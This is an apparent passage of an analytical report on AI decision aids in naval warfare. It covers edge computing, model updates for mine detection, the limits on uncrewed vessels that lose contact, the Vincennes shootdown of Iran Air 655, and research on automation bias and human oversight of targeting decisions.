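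The display also has to show whether links and sensors are working. A crew can test its IFF by challenging an aircraft it already knows to be friendly, such as its own helicopter. If the helicopter's reply does not appear, the display should mark other contacts as "IFF unavailable" instead of leaving a blank that looks like a refusal to answer. This warning should appear beside the target when somebody relies on the missing reply, because a crew that hears a general alarm 11 times a day will soon ignore it. The incoming watch should have to acknowledge every open fault. The system should treat repeated resets as one continuing fault and report it automatically to the admiral, so that he can give the air-defence role to another ship.

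A call to cease fire must reach the people who control the missiles. The 40 seconds between the two launches left little time for a warning to pass from the lawyer's screen through the admiral's staff to the cruiser. Anyone in the group who sees a friend in danger should be able to call the firing ship directly, on a voice circuit that still works when the data link is down. They should repeat the call until the ship acknowledges it. The Navy already had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but a code word alone does not ensure that the warning reaches the firing ship.

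An enemy might imitate a call to stop firing, and a mistaken call could leave a ship undefended. The caller should therefore authenticate the call and name a particular track or area, so that the ship can keep firing at other targets. The captain should be able to override the call only if the ship's own sensors show an attack that requires an immediate response. Strike groups can practise this by making the call during a simulated missile attack and timing how long the firing ship takes to stop.

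## Edge computing on ships and uncrewed vessels

Edge computing means processing data on the ship, aircraft or uncrewed vessel that collects them instead of in a distant data centre. A poor radio link can carry a short message, such as a call to cease fire, but recordings from a ship's radars, sonars and cameras are far larger, so navies have to decide where to analyse them. Edge computing keeps software working when the link fails, but it can also prevent anyone outside the ship from checking the results.

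### What a link can carry

A camera that records at 10 megabits a second fills a terabyte in about nine days. Sending that terabyte ashore at 2 megabits a second takes five times as long:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 2,000,000 bits per second = 4,000,000 seconds, or about 46 days

A link 50 times faster would take only 22 hours, but a warship has many sensors, and its crew also needs the link for other things.

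Sending a question through a satellite in high orbit and getting the answer back adds about half a second of signal delay, which hardly affects a 48-second decision window. For a surface ship, limited capacity and unreliable links are therefore better reasons for edge computing than delay.

Delay is an obstacle under water. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so submerged vehicles communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. Over 15 km, a signal and its reply take 20 seconds. Acoustic links over such distances also have low data rates. At 5 kilobits a second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes about 27 minutes to send, so an operator who wants to see the full image before approving each target can handle about two an hour.

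A ship can lose its link if an enemy jams it or equipment fails, and a captain may order radio silence because an enemy can locate a ship by its transmissions. Babick calls cloud-based AI "a peacetime tool" for this reason. He is a retired naval officer who now works for EdgeRunner, a company that sells edge AI, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the French Navy (Marine nationale) shares his concern. It warns that new satellite and radio links can make a force easier to detect and more exposed to cyberattack, and it wants to keep a basic set of discreet, robust links.

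A ship that is not transmitting can still receive warnings and orders from headquarters, but headquarters cannot see what the crew sees or confirm that an order arrived.

| | Processing ashore | On a crewed ship | On an uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About half a second by high-orbit satellite, plus time to send the data | Very short | Very short, unless a distant person must answer |
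| Bandwidth | Raw data must cross the link | Only results need to cross it | Only results, and very few of those under water |
| Computing power | Greatest | Limited by space, power and cooling | Usually least |
| Effect of jamming the link | No new data arrive and no advice gets back | Software and crew keep working | Software keeps working without supervision |
| Human review | Analysts, engineers and lawyers | A small and often tired crew | None without a link |

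An attack on a data centre ashore, its power supply or its connection could deprive a whole navy of its surveillance picture (Valenti, 2025, *The naval AI paradox*). But no ship can match a data centre's computing power, and heat limits how much computing equipment a ship can carry. Naval Group's *The Amiral Ronarc’h put to the test at sea* reports that temperatures of 36 or 37°C put pressure on the new French frigate's cooling and its onboard data centres.

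Most navies will therefore use both. In AFCEA's *Data at the Edge*, Captain Jesse Black of the US Naval Research Laboratory compares the arrangement to a smart car, which avoids pedestrians by itself but sends data back to its manufacturer to improve the system.

### The data hub on the *Provence*

The frigate *Provence* was the first French ship to carry a data hub, which the navy installed experimentally in about 2023. According to Valenti, the hub stores and compares raw data from the combat system, cameras, electronic warfare receivers and intelligence feeds. In early trials, it helped watch teams understand situations that the older combat system had difficulty interpreting. Valenti does not say how often this happened, or whether the hub ever misled the teams. In 2025 the navy fitted hubs to six platforms in its carrier group, including a submarine, a patrol aircraft and a helicopter,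 to test combining data across the force.

In *Au cœur de l'action en mer Rouge*, Duchêne interviewed Captain Pascal Forissier, who took the *Provence* to the Red Sea in late 2024. Forissier said the AI relieves operators of routine tasks and helps produce reports quickly, but described the systems as still experimental. Data specialists sometimes sail with the ship and adapt the AI's code during operations.

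The Red Sea shows why a crew might want such changes. Forissier described remote-controlled skiffs full of explosives, which the Houthis had disguised as fishing boats by putting dummies on board. A classifier that had learned to treat people on deck as a sign of a harmless boat would misclassify these skiffs. But a hurried correction that made it ignore people on deck would endanger real fishermen, who use the same kind of skiff. A specialist on board might write the correction in a day, but could hardly gather enough pictures of real fishing crews in that time to test it.

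The hubs are also meant to work alone. Cols Bleus' *La stratégie SIGNAL appliquée au combat aéromaritime* (2025) describes a fictional battle in which an attack jams communications, and the hubs keep the AI running so that each unit can continue its mission autonomously. The AI also recommends the best action, such as striking a target before it becomes a threat. A crew that receives such advice during jamming cannot consult anyone outside the ship about it.

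Babick sets out what a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command, should demand from onboard AI by 2027. It should:

- work fully offline without getting worse;
- show its reasoning and the data behind it;
- run without destabilising the ship's networks;
- measurably reduce the crew's workload;
- fail "loudly enough" for the watch to notice before harm results.

The first demand is hard to meet if the ship normally uses a larger model ashore and switches to a smaller one when the link drops. The crew would then get worse advice just when an enemy was jamming the link. The navy can avoid this by using the small model all the time, or it can at least have the display show which model produced each answer.

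The last demand is harder still, since a confident misidentification triggers no warning.

Babick also wants crews to be able to do without the AI. He distinguishes an aid, which improves the crew's work but leaves no gap when it fails, from infrastructure, which the ship cannot work without. He warns that satellite navigation eroded sailors' ability to navigate by the stars. The French plan to design new ships around shared data seems to lead towards infrastructure. That may be unavoidable against fast missiles, since no crew can do the calculations by hand. Babick's rule is practical for identifying a skiff, and a ship can test whether its crew can manage without the AI by switching it off during exercises.

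### From training to the next update

Engineers usually train a model ashore, where they have labelled data and powerful computers. If the model finds mines in sonar images from an underwater vehicle, its training data limit where it will work. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, notes on a page by the software company Latent AI that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from that off Hawaii. Rocks or old oil drums that are common in one place may be absent from every training image.

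The trained model may be too large for the vehicle's computer, so engineers compress it. A common method, quantisation, stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. A model with 100 million 32-bit numbers takes up 400 megabytes. Storing each number in 8 bits, which allow only 256 different values, reduces the size to 100 megabytes and the transfer time over a 2-megabit-per-second link from about 27 minutes to 7.

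The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* describes a compression tool that causes "minimal accuracy loss", but gives no figure. A small average loss can hide a serious one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show mines, and the original model finds 95 of them while the compressed one finds 80. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points, but the vehicle misses four times as many mines. Engineers therefore need to test the compressed version separately and report missed mines as well as overall accuracy.

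Small tests cannot show that a model is safe. A model that finds all 50 mines in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent at that level, it would have to find about 300 mines without a miss.

Once a model is installed, different ships may run different versions of it, sometimes deliberately, because a model adapted to the Baltic may do badly in the Gulf. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, an official working on underwater target recognition expects to need "a fleet of models" and registries to keep track of them. A registry should record each version's training data, test results and location. The registry can be out of date when a ship is under radio silence, so every label a ship shares should carry the version number of the model that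 produced it. When two ships label a contact differently, operators can then check whether the software explains the difference.

While a model is in use, software can compare new images with its training data and warn when they differ, a change engineers call data drift. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists such a tool. A warning shows that conditions have changed, but the model's answers may still be correct. The model can also miss a threat without a warning, because a mine shaped to resemble an ordinary rock may cause no drift.

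An update starts the process again, often with less time for testing. Retraining a model on a new type of mine can make it worse at recognising older ones. If the navy tests the update only on the new type before approving it, it won't notice any such decline until a vehicle fails to detect an older mine at sea.

### Mine detection in six days

The US Navy's Project AMMO began in 2022, when five companies received agreements to build tools for training, tracking and replacing the mine-detection models on underwater vehicles. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them to operators. According to ExecutiveBiz, updating the models this way took 97 per cent less time than before.

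The published figures vary. Verdict, citing DIU, reports a reduction from six months to a few days, which is consistent with 97 per cent. Domino Data Lab (2024), one of the five companies, announced a reduction in retraining time "from months to weeks". Its *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that retraining took six days instead of 12 months, and installation six days instead of six months. It adds that the Navy had previously tied software updates to the vehicles' maintenance schedule, so part of the gain came from no longer waiting for maintenance, which does not affect a model's quality.

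The Navy has since awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Reuters' *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system* links the contract to the search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for the strait in a week rather than a year. The company offered this as an illustration, and Reuters does not report that the Navy had done it.

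These figures all measure time, and none gives the share of mines that the updated models missed, how often the models raised false alarms, or how much they were tested before use. A false alarm requires a closer look, but a missed mine in a channel the navy has declared clear can sink a merchant ship.

Slow updates can also kill people, because a model that cannot recognise a new type of mine will keep missing it for months. Operators can run the old and new models on the same images and investigate whatever either one flags. This produces more false alarms, but it still flags any object the old model would have found. If the vehicle's computer is too small to run both models, the ship can run the second one after recovering the vehicle.

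The Navy's incentives favour speed. The key measure in its July 2026 strategy is the time from capturing data to producing an effect, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. That time could shorten while the models got worse, so the Navy should publish error rates beside it.

Outside oversight is also limited. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Even if others approve individual updates, three people could hardly examine how every programme handles them.

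### What local processing gives and removes

Onboard processing can give a crew more time, mainly by sorting data that nobody ashore would have received in time to read. It also lets a ship keep using its software when it loses its link to shore, and a crew defending itself has a strong claim to tools that work under attack.

The gain in privacy is less certain. A patrol boat could analyse its camera pictures on board, report one vessel in distress and delete the images of 50 fishing crews. But an onboard hub can also store far more raw data than the ship used to keep. Cols Bleus' *Les grandes étapes de valorisation de la donnée dans la Marine* (2024) shows data from hub-equipped ships going ashore for reuse by the navy and outside bodies, including industry. A recording taken ashore on a disk is no more private than one sent by satellite, so whether fishing crews gain any privacy depends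 on what the navy deletes.

The main drawback of keeping data on board is the loss of outside review. When the *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets, a lawyer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile. An outsider cannot do that if the evidence never leaves the ship. Remote reviewers also make mistakes and may distract a crew with questions, but they are usually under less pressure.

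Reviewers can assess a decision over a working link without receiving all the raw data. A 50-kilobyte message with a small picture, the proposed label and the main evidence takes a fifth of a second to send at 2 megabits a second. Limited bandwidth is therefore a poor reason to leave reviewers out of a decision to board or fire, except under water, where the same message takes well over a minute. Radio silence and jamming are better reasons, but a crew facing either should postpone any use of force that can wait.

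### When an uncrewed vessel loses contact

The problem is hardest on uncrewed vessels. In October 2026 the US Navy's *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. The Navy did not disclose the vessel's payload, but the acting Navy secretary spoke of "having more guns out there", according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* Submerged vehicles are normally out of contact, so their designers must decide in advance what the vehicles will do on their own.

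| Behaviour | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Patrols near a base or parent ship | The enemy follows it, or jams the link to end the mission |
| Wait | Short interruptions in open water | It obstructs shipping or falls into enemy hands |
| Observe | Surveillance of a fixed area for a set time | It records people for longer than anyone intended |
| Defend itself | Attack by a missile or drone | It fires at fishermen or a friendly aircraft |
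| Continue | Mapping the seabed or searching for mines | It carries out orders that events have overtaken |

Stopping whenever the link fails is safest for bystanders, but it lets anyone with a jammer end the mission. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute drew this lesson from Ukraine in 2023 and concluded that future drones would have to do more complicated tasks without radio. *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a report by French master's students, similarly recommends more autonomy after a loss of signal, under strict rules of engagement set beforehand.

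The risk of losing contact is a good argument for letting a vessel navigate, search and observe alone, but a weaker one for letting it attack. A mine-hunter whose communications are jammed can still map suspicious objects, and the decision to destroy any of them can wait until it regains contact. The Defense Innovation Unit takes a similar approach in a competition for mine-destroying systems, which must maintain an encrypted link good enough for a person to identify the target and authorise the engagement.

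An uncrewed vessel may be out of contact for days, during which a ceasefire may begin or a ferry may enter the area. Defenders of autonomous attack can reply that navies already use weapons they cannot recall, such as torpedoes and many missiles. But a missile flies for only minutes, and the commander's information changes little in that time. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines addresses a similar danger by banning unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

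An uncrewed vessel's permission to use force should lapse unless an officer renews it by radio, just as a crewed ship's authorisation for automatic fire should lapse without renewal. The vessel's mission orders, which are a form of human control, can set this limit. A surface vessel can receive the renewal without transmitting, but a submerged one must come up for it, and the time between checks determines how far it can travel on old orders. At 3 knots, a vehicle that checks every six hours can cover 18 nautical miles in that time.

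An uncrewed vessel needs a narrower self-defence rule than a crewed ship, because nobody aboard can die. If fishermen approach it out of curiosity or try to tow it away, it can sound a warning and move off, but the loss of a machine does not justify killing them. Destroying an incoming missile is easier to justify because a missile has no crew, but this requires confidence that the object is not an aircraft, and the guns described earlier cannot always distinguish the two. The US exemption for defensive weapons depends on an operator supervising them, so it does not cover a vessel that is out of contact.

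An uncrewed patrol vessel in peacetime should break radio silence if it finds people in danger. Sending a distress message to any nearby ship may be the only help it can give, and that matters more than keeping a fisheries patrol secret.

### Records to keep on board

When nobody outside can watch a decision, the onboard log may be the only evidence of how it came about. It should contain:

- the sensor data from before and after each alert or use of force;
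- the model's version, output and confidence score;
- what the display showed, and what the crew or operator did;
- the orders, area limits and expiry time then in force;
- faults, lost links and attempts to restore them;
- every software update, with its test results and the name of the person who approved it.

Without the sensor data, an investigator who finds the label "hostile, 0.91" cannot tell whether the boat looked hostile to anyone else. Investigators also need the display record to establish what the officer knew, which matters when others decide who was to blame.

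Keeping all video is expensive and intrusive. One camera at 10 megabits a second produces 108 gigabytes a day. If the vessel has 20 alerts a day and saves the five minutes before and after each one, it keeps about 15 gigabytes of that. It can delete the rest, except for a small random sample used to check for missed contacts.

Investigators must also be able to trust the log. Software can calculate a fingerprint of each entry, which is a short number that no longer matches if anyone changes the entry, and store it in the next entry. A fingerprint is 32 bytes, small enough to send even over a slow acoustic link. If the vessel sends one ashore after each important event, investigators can later check that nobody has rewritten the log up to that point, but they cannot tell from this whether the sensors worked properly.

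### If somebody captures the vessel

Uncrewed vessels face a realistic risk of capture. In 2016 a Chinese warship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. In 2022 Iran briefly seized two uncrewed American boats in the Red Sea.

Anyone who captures a vessel and can read its computer may find pictures of other people's boats, the vessel's patrol routes and the model itself. AFCEA's article describes choosing which algorithms to expose to this risk as a difficult balance. With a copy of the model, an enemy could test thousands of disguises until one worked, and that disguise might then work against every vessel running the same version. After a capture, the owner should therefore assume that the enemy knows the model's weaknesses. The owner would urgently need to replace the model across the fleet, which again creates pressure to skip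 tests.

*Robotisation du champ de bataille* lists emergency data erasure among the protections that onboard systems need. But if a vessel had just fired on a fishing boat, erasing everything would also destroy the evidence. The vessel can instead keep its log and encrypt it with a key that only locks the data, while the key that unlocks the data stays ashore, so a captor cannot read the log. This method cannot protect the model, because the vessel's own computer must be able to read the model to run it, so the vessel should erase the model first.

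Even an encrypted log is lost to its owner if the vessel sinks or a captor keeps it. An armed vessel should therefore send a short account of any use of force as soon as it regains a communications link, and carry a second encrypted copy of the log in a capsule that floats free if the vessel sinks. Merchant ships already carry voyage recorders that float free in this way. In wartime the capsule should not transmit until its owner signals it, because a radio beacon would also lead the enemy to it.

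## How people judge machine advice under pressure

Onboard recordings can also reveal mistakes that a crew does not know it has made. The best-documented example is from 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the ship's surviving data tapes with the crew's testimony minute by minute.

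### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iranian armed boats had fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT the cruiser and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on the boats. During the fight, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

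- **06:47:** The cruiser's radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy".
- **06:49:** The crew begins radio warnings, which nobody answers.
- **06:50:** The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14s. Another crew member labels the track "F-14" on a large screen. One of the ship's two guns jams.
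- **06:51:** With the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns. He agrees but orders a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raises a hand to acknowledge him.
- **06:52:** The aircraft passes 20 miles, and Rogers holds fire.
- **06:53:** At about 15 miles, a petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is losing height. Rogers decides to fire.
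- **06:54:** Two missiles leave the ship. The first hits the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet.

The tapes contradict the crew on almost every point that made the aircraft look like an attacker.

| | What the ship's systems recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only a civilian code, 6760 | A military code linked to F-14s, and a different civilian code |
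| Height at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centre | Off the usual route and turning to attack |

People on the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, judged the aircraft more accurately than the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Two of them thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims, and one remembered saying so to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. The frigate's captain separately decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, but the *Vincennes* still shot it down.

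### Why correct data did not prevent the error

The false identity began when the identification supervisor wrongly attributed a real IFF reply to Flight 655, which the combat system never did. He was using a control box separate from that system and had to set by hand the range at which it picked up replies. He left the range set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. According to the US Department of Defense, a military aircraft on the ground probably sent the reply, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried it to the ship.

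After that, the crew interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit an F-14. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's later judgments stay too close to their first one. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, but an airliner could not receive those on the military frequency, and its pilots may not have been listening to the civilian emergency frequency. The ship detected no radar signal from the aircraft, but fighters can fly with their radar off. Rogers thought airliners kept to the exact centre of the airway, which was 20 miles wide.

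Recent experience also misled the crew. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. But ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to who was flying. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while the inquiry lists only eight F-14 patrols for roughly the week before. The gunfight made a military flight likelier than usual, but an airliner remained a strong possibility.

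The reports of falling height are harder to explain. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to match what they expect. He also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had confused height with range or had called out only the range. If a voice says "eleven, ten, nine" as an aircraft approaches, a listener who expects an attack may hear thousands of feet. The inquiry could not settle the matter, but it did trace one false memory. A supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

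The ship's consoles showed the correct height only as a number on a small read-out. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show height. The officer advising him on air defence did not check the read-out directly in front of him. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. He was also acting as the ship's radio talker, and the officer who normally coordinated air defence had been replaced by a less experienced one. Rogers was concentrating on the boats. The ship was making tight turns at 30 knots to give the gun that still worked a clear line of fire, and the turns threw books and equipment to the deck.

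The crew therefore trusted a stray IFF reply too much and the combat system's record too little. Both readings came from machines, so the crew needed to know which one belonged to the aircraft, and telling them to rely more on the machine would not have been enough.

### Disputes over the inquiry

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. The two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist thought the false reports "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought knowing the correct height would probably not have changed the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

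Crowe is right that the correct height would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter, which suggests that contrary evidence could still influence him. Reports of a dive reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

The crew's errors also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. The height and speed closely match the ship's report to its superiors. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that leaked findings then blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. This was only partly fair. Aegis had recorded the flight correctly, but Fogarty himself recommended changing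 the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF range follow the selected aircraft.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn. Fogarty held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near the fighting, and Crowe called Iran principally responsible. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate and unlawful. Crowe later acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters. David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, wrote that the crew of the *Vincennes* had been eager to show what Aegis could do. If he was right, a better display would have corrected only part of the problem.

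Accounts also differ on whether the software's track numbering misled Rogers. Aegis changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft. Some later accounts say that Rogers asked about the old number and was told about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry's timeline shows that an operator looked at the distant aircraft for five seconds, but it records no such exchange with Rogers.

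### A decision aid designed for ambiguity

The *Vincennes* and *Stark* incidents led the US Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris. Its researchers first watched teams use six workstations, modelled on an Aegis combat information centre, to defend a simulated ship. Most of the errors they recorded were omissions, in which teams failed to take defensive measures, missed steps that the rules of engagement required, or overlooked an important contact.

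Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the aid that the programme built for captains and their tactical action officers. It has six parts:

- The track summary gives an object's current position, course, speed and height, and whether the software considers it a threat.
- The track history draws changes in height, speed, course and range, so that nobody has to remember earlier numbers.
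- The response manager shows the earliest and latest moment at which each planned action would work.
- The basis for assessment lists the evidence for and against each interpretation, and what an officer must assume to accept it.
- The comparison to normal values shows which features fit a threat and which do not.
- The priority list ranks all contacts and records past alerts.

On such a display, Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line. To accept that it was an attacker, an officer would have had to assume that a fighter was sending a civilian code and climbing as it attacked. That is possible, but people can question the assumption more easily when they see it written down. The designers also preferred showing the situation to only giving an instruction, because an officer who sees "engage" has to work backwards to find the reasons. Officers who tried early versions wanted access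 to the raw data before deciding to fire.

Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the aid with eight expert Navy teams in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). Teams used their existing system either on its own or with the aid. With the aid, they needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

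These results are encouraging, partly because the participants were experienced officers. But only eight teams took part, and the people who ran the test had helped design the aid. The main results show more defensive action, but they do not show whether the aid reduced attacks on friendly forces, as Hutchins and colleagues had expected it to. The aid also received its data directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not reproduce the kind of fault that left the *Gettysburg*'s crew with false confidence in its displays. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans to combine the aid with training, which makes sense because the *Vincennes* had problems with both its displays and its teamwork.

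### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. It can make people act on wrong advice, or miss a problem because no alarm sounded.

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, some with a usually reliable computer aid and some without. Students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the events that needed a response. Those with it noticed only 59 per cent of the events that it failed to flag. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they could see accurate instruments that contradicted it.

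Professional experience does not remove the problem. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, though other instruments showed it was running normally. About two-thirds later remembered at least one sign of fire that had not been there, much as sailors on the *Vincennes* remembered a descent that had not happened.

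Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest military-themed experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after receiving advice described as coming from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make naval officers more confident without improving their judgement. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, and did not train anyone.

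In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked more than 500 people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent. They could not check the images again, whereas an officer in a combat information centre can look at another sensor if there is time.

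People often ignore sound advice from a machine after many false alarms or one memorable failure. A navy that warns its officers only about automation bias, the opposite error, may make them more likely to do this.

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without being able to assess them, and even an alert and conscientious person can do it. The regional commander who agreed that the *Vincennes* could fire had no live data link for checking the identification. He relied on a crew's advice, but a remote officer who receives only a software-generated label and a request for approval is in the same position.

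A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, since the advice may be good. Suppose that software recommends firing 1,000 times during exercises, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. An officer who approves everything makes 50 mistakes. A more careful officer catches half of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 4 per cent of the 950 correct ones:

25 mistaken attacks + 38 missed threats = 63 mistakes

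The officer who never checks the machine's advice has higher overall accuracy, but his approvals would lead to twice as many mistaken attacks. Navies should therefore measure how often officers accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject correct advice. This requires putting known errors into exercises.

### How doctrine and training change reliance

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that two crews can use similar automation very differently. They compare the US Army's Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system, with the Navy's Aegis. Both can detect, track and engage targets with little human help, but the two services developed different doctrine and training for them.

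Besides the British Tornado, Patriot batteries shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which people could not judge each target, but it was a poor fit for the actual war, which involved many friendly aircraft and comparatively few enemy missiles.

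Aegis captains can set in advance how much the system may do against particular kinds of threat, from giving advice to firing automatically. For example, a captain can require a person's approval before the system fires on aircraft but give it more freedom against sea-skimming missiles. Crews practise with these settings and captains are personally accountable for them, which gives officers more reason to learn when the automation is likely to fail.

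The comparison of Patriot and Aegis is good evidence that reliance depends on the organisation as well as the software. It does not show that the Navy's method is safe, since the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* were both Aegis ships. The two systems' error rates also can't be compared fairly, because Patriot crews often face ballistic missiles, which leave little time, and no one has published how many hours each system spent near friendly aircraft.

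### What mariners say and what they do

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of professional mariners and nautical students in Belgium, run between December 2025 and mid-April 2026 for a defence-funded project. Participants looked at still images of two collision risks, one simple and one in dense traffic, and said what they would do. They then saw what a "maritime assistant" recommended, with scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced its decision. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch.

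Participants' stated trust in the assistant was cautious. On a five-point scale, the median answer was 2 (mild disagreement) for statements calling it unreliable, deceptive or suspicious, and a neutral 3 for positive statements about trust. Trust hardly differed between the simple and the crowded scene, and neither age nor time at sea made a statistically significant difference. In written comments, participants welcomed help in understanding traffic but worried about false GPS signals, extra alarms and young officers who would stop thinking for themselves.

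Participants generally said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant always gave the correct answer and most of them had already chosen suitable actions. The survey cannot show whether they would have followed a wrong recommendation or rejected a correct one that contradicted them. Jirak and colleagues reasonably conclude that designers should aim for reliance that matches the system's reliability instead of trying to increase trust, but testing for that requires advice that is sometimes wrong.

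### Which safeguards fit into seconds

Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations that include contrary evidence, such as those in the TADMUS aid, are more promising. So are contrastive explanations, which compare the recommended action with an alternative, for example by showing why a ship should turn to starboard instead of slowing down. With 48 seconds to decide, an officer has no time to read a paragraph but can take in a rising line within a second or two.

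Confidence figures are quicker to read, and some evidence suggests that they help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuously updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. The information was useful because the aid's confidence reflected its accuracy in those conditions, whereas a classifier that reports high confidence when it misidentifies an unfamiliar boat would mislead an officer faster.

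A forced delay can make people think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such measures on 199 people doing an online task about choosing healthier ingredients. Some had to wait for the advice, and others had to answer before they saw it. As a group, the measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though people liked them less. A 30-second wait would use up most of a 48-second window and is impossible when only five seconds remain. It would do almost no harm before a boarding, and it would have fit within the almost four minutes Rogers had after he learned of Flight 655. Asking an operator to make his own identification before he sees the software's can reduce anchoring with less delay, because both can work at the same time.

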